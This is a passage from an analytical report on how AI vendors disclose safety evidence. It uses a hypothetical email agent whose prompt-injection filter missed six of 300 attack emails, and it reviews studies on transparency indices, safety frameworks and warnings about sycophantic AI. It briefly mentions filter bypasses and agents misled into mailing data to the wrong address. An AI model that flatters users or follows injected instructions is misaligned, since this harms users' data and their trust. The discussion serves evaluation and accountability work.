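In *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025), Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues tested whether customers respond to a formal proof. They asked 520 people in Germany to imagine inheriting €100,000 and deciding how much of it to let an adviser invest. One group had a human adviser. The other three had an AI adviser, either with no quality assurance, with certification from the testing agency TÜV, or with a formal proof that it followed customers' preferences.

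| | No assurance | Certified | Formally verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average trust, from 1 to 5 | 3.16 | 3.06 | 3.04 |
| Average investment | €51,673 | €54,454 | €56,020 |
| Median investment | €50,000 | €50,000 | €65,000 |
| Sense of knowing how the adviser works, from 1 to 5 | 2.95 | 3.16 | 3.30 |

The differences in trust and investment, including the gap between the medians, could easily be due to chance. But the experiment was too small to rule out a useful effect. Based on the published averages, a proof could plausibly do anything from lowering the average investment by about €3,000 to raising it by about €12,000. The money was also imaginary, so the participants' choices only approximate real ones.

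The only clear effect was that people with the verified adviser felt they understood it better, although few of them could have checked a proof. If the email vendor advertised its verified gate, customers might also feel better informed without knowing that the proof covers only the recipients' addresses.

Tausch and colleagues told participants what each kind of assurance did not cover, for example that certification did not ensure that the adviser worked correctly. The labels in de Almeida's experiments came with no such warning, which may be one reason they raised trust and the assurances in Tausch's study did not. But the studies differed in many other ways, so this is only a guess.

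Participants then learned whether their investment had made or lost money, which affected their trust much more than the type of assurance did. Customers of the email agent may judge it by results too. If a criminal copies their mail without leaving a trace, they will keep trusting the agent.

### What vendors publish

Surveys of AI companies' documents suggest that many vendors see little advantage in publishing more. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, such as whether a company discloses its sources of training data. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

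Part of the fall may come from changes to the indicators and to the list of companies. But some companies also withdrew information. In 2024, for example, AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power and energy it used for training, but in 2025 it did not. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its tests, so readers can't tell whether a model was trained on the test questions.

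Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that such companies want to avoid a very low rank but have little incentive to earn a high one. If buyers penalized companies for not disclosing, as the theory predicts, the better companies would keep publishing until they stood out from the average.

The three highest scorers sell mainly to businesses. This may be because business customers ask for evidence before they buy, which would be encouraging for the email vendor. But the index doesn't test this explanation. Companies that prepared their own transparency reports also scored considerably higher, so the scores partly reflect the effort companies put into reporting.

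In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) examined 186 reports that developers published with their models, and asked developers why they leave things out. The researchers rated the detail on seven topics, including bias, privacy and environmental impact, from 0 (nothing) to 3 (a full account). Developers' reports averaged 0.77, compared with 2.64 for third-party evaluations. The comparison is somewhat unfair to developers, because the researchers found the third-party studies by searching for work on these topics, whereas a developer's report scored 0 on any topic it didn't mention.

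Reporting on environmental costs fell sharply after the third quarter of 2023, although companies had already shown they could report them. One developer said that the environment had become "a touchy subject" and that companies didn't want to look bad. Another said that evaluations often go ahead only if they help sell the product, affect business results or are required by regulation. Only ten people were interviewed, but these answers fit the theory that vendors withhold what would count against them.

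A company can also publish a document that commits it to very little. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored 12 companies' safety frameworks on 65 criteria taken from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted the best practice of its peers on every criterion would score 54%, so stricter commitments are possible.

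Many of the frameworks promise that the company "may consider" an action or will act "as appropriate". Outsiders can rarely show that a company has broken such a promise. Because SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own frameworks, it may encourage them to write vague ones.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) tries to look beyond documents by adding benchmark results and a survey of companies. Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators. Anthropic came first with a C+, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The report calls stated commitments "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice", yet much of its own evidence is what companies say about themselves, and one indicator gives them credit for answering the survey. Its evidence cutoff was 3 June, two months before Anthropic disclosed that 133 million contractor exchanges had bypassed its biological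 filters.

These surveys mostly score what companies publish, not how safe their products are. The email vendor could raise its transparency score by publishing a detailed report of a test in which half the attacks succeeded. Publishing the report would not make its agent safer, but it would make it much easier for buyers to see the weakness and choose another product.

### Should the evidence be public?

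Ajeya Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, argues for publishing as much evidence as possible. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) mainly discusses the risk that humanity loses control of AI. Cotra argues that companies' claims about this risk are too vague to verify, and that nobody has a settled method for measuring it. Cotra therefore wants outside investigators to produce new evidence and publish enough of it for readers to reach their own conclusions.

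Cotra expects three benefits. Companies could learn which safety methods work elsewhere and try them on their own models. Scientists outside the industry, who have less to gain from rapid development than the companies' employees, could help set standards. Readers could also judge the evaluators, which would make it harder for a company to get away with hiring a friendly one.

The best argument for confidentiality is that some evidence helps attackers. If the email vendor published the six emails that got past its filter, criminals could copy them the same day. This is a reason to withhold the text until the filter is fixed, but the vendor could still publish the number of emails at once.

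Companies also have trade secrets to protect. Anthropic gave this kind of reason for removing most of the key evidence from METR's study of its research speed. Cotra accepts that evaluators have to allow some redactions of intellectual property, and acknowledges that METR's Hugging Face report left out the investigators' prompts and code. A company can often publish a result without its method, but in a study like the one on research speed, many of the results are sensitive too.

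The first benefit Cotra lists, that companies would learn from one another, conflicts with the worry about helping rivals. A rival would become safer by copying a better way to monitor agents, and more powerful by copying a faster training method. Some information does both, and the company that owns it has an interest in calling it dangerous to share. Companies could exchange safety evidence privately, but Cotra reports that people have tried this and found it very difficult. Private exchange would also leave out independent scientists.

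Publishing evidence can also hurt honest vendors. If customers leave the one vendor that admits a weakness, other vendors may decide not to look for their own. Reuel and colleagues suggest legal protection for companies that report in good faith, along with standard templates. Templates would help because every vendor would have to answer the same questions, and a blank answer would be easy to see.

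Cotra's case is strongest where experts still disagree about what the evidence means, since an evaluator's verdict is then only one opinion. For prompt injection, testers can at least count the emails that an agent sends to the wrong address. The email vendor could therefore keep more of its material private and still be believed, provided that someone independent has checked it. It might divide its evidence like this:

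| Evidence | Main risk of publishing it | Who could see it |
|---|---|---|
| Version, date, number of attacks and number of successes | Embarrassment | Everyone |
| What the attackers knew and how long they had | Small | Everyone |
| Attack emails that still work | Criminals copy them | Customers' security staff and evaluators, under a confidentiality agreement |
| The filter's code and training data | Attackers and rivals study them | An evaluator on the vendor's premises |

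### Two versions of the vendor's page

Suppose the vendor's marketing team writes this for the website:

> Our agent comes with a 300-attack security harness that keeps your inbox safe from prompt injection.

A customer would probably think the harness runs in the inbox and stops attacks there, but it is only the vendor's test software. Because the sentence gives no version or date, it can also stay on the website for years after the last test.

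An engineer might prefer this:

> The agent's filter looks for hidden instructions in incoming mail. We test it with separate software that does not run in or protect your account. In our latest test, in March 2026, the filter in version 4.2 missed six of 300 attack emails. None of the six caused the agent to send out customer data. Anyone can download the scoring software. Customers and prospective customers can read the attack emails and full results under a confidentiality agreement. No outside organisation has reviewed the emails or the results.

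A vendor's page that offers to share its results is more credible than a marketing claim with no such offer, partly because the page would be risky to fake. If a bank asks for the results and the vendor has none, the bank has caught the vendor in a lie. But the offer deters lying only if customers sometimes accept it, so a buyer should ask for the results even if it plans to read only a few pages.

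The engineer's page also contains three admissions: the tests don't protect the customer, the filter missed six attacks, and nobody independent has checked the results. Some studies suggest that admissions like these reduce credibility only slightly. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested warnings about an AI system that flatters its users. Among 2,610 participants, the two stronger warnings slightly lowered trust (by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations) and stated willingness to return (by 0.11 to 0.15). The warnings barely changed how much the system's advice influenced people.

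*The Data-Dollars Tradeoff* (2026) comes closer to measuring purchasing decisions. In a simulated online shop, 610 participants chose whether to use an AI service that would benefit them financially but might leak their data. When they knew the probability of a leak, about half chose the service, whether or not there was a threat. This gives the vendor some reason to state a risk as a number, such as six missed attacks in 300.

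Other evidence is less encouraging for honest vendors. In *AI-washing* (2025), about 400 people learned both what a company said about its use of AI and what it really did. Companies that used AI but denied it received much lower ratings than companies that truthfully said they used none (2.12 compared with 3.39, a difference of about one standard deviation). Companies that falsely claimed to use AI suffered no significant penalty. If customers are equally forgiving of exaggerated security claims, such claims may do a vendor little harm even after someone exposes them. But customers might be less forgiving of a false security claim, because it can cost them money.

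None of these studies measured how companies choose security products, so the effect on the email vendor's sales can only be inferred. As an invented example, suppose the engineer's page would lose 10 sales that the marketing team's page would win, but customers who discovered the truth about the harness would cancel 50 contracts. The engineer's page would then be better for sales if the chance of discovery were above 20%. A bank's security staff are much more likely to discover the truth than a family using the agent at home, so the commercial case for candour is stronger when the vendor sells to banks.

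The vendor could measure how the admissions affect sales in the short term. It could show half its visitors the engineer's page and the other half a shorter page that is also accurate, then count how many in each group start a trial, ask for the results and eventually buy. It shouldn't test the marketing team's sentence on real customers, because the sentence is misleading. To learn whether candour keeps customers after a successful attack, the vendor would have to follow both groups for much longer.
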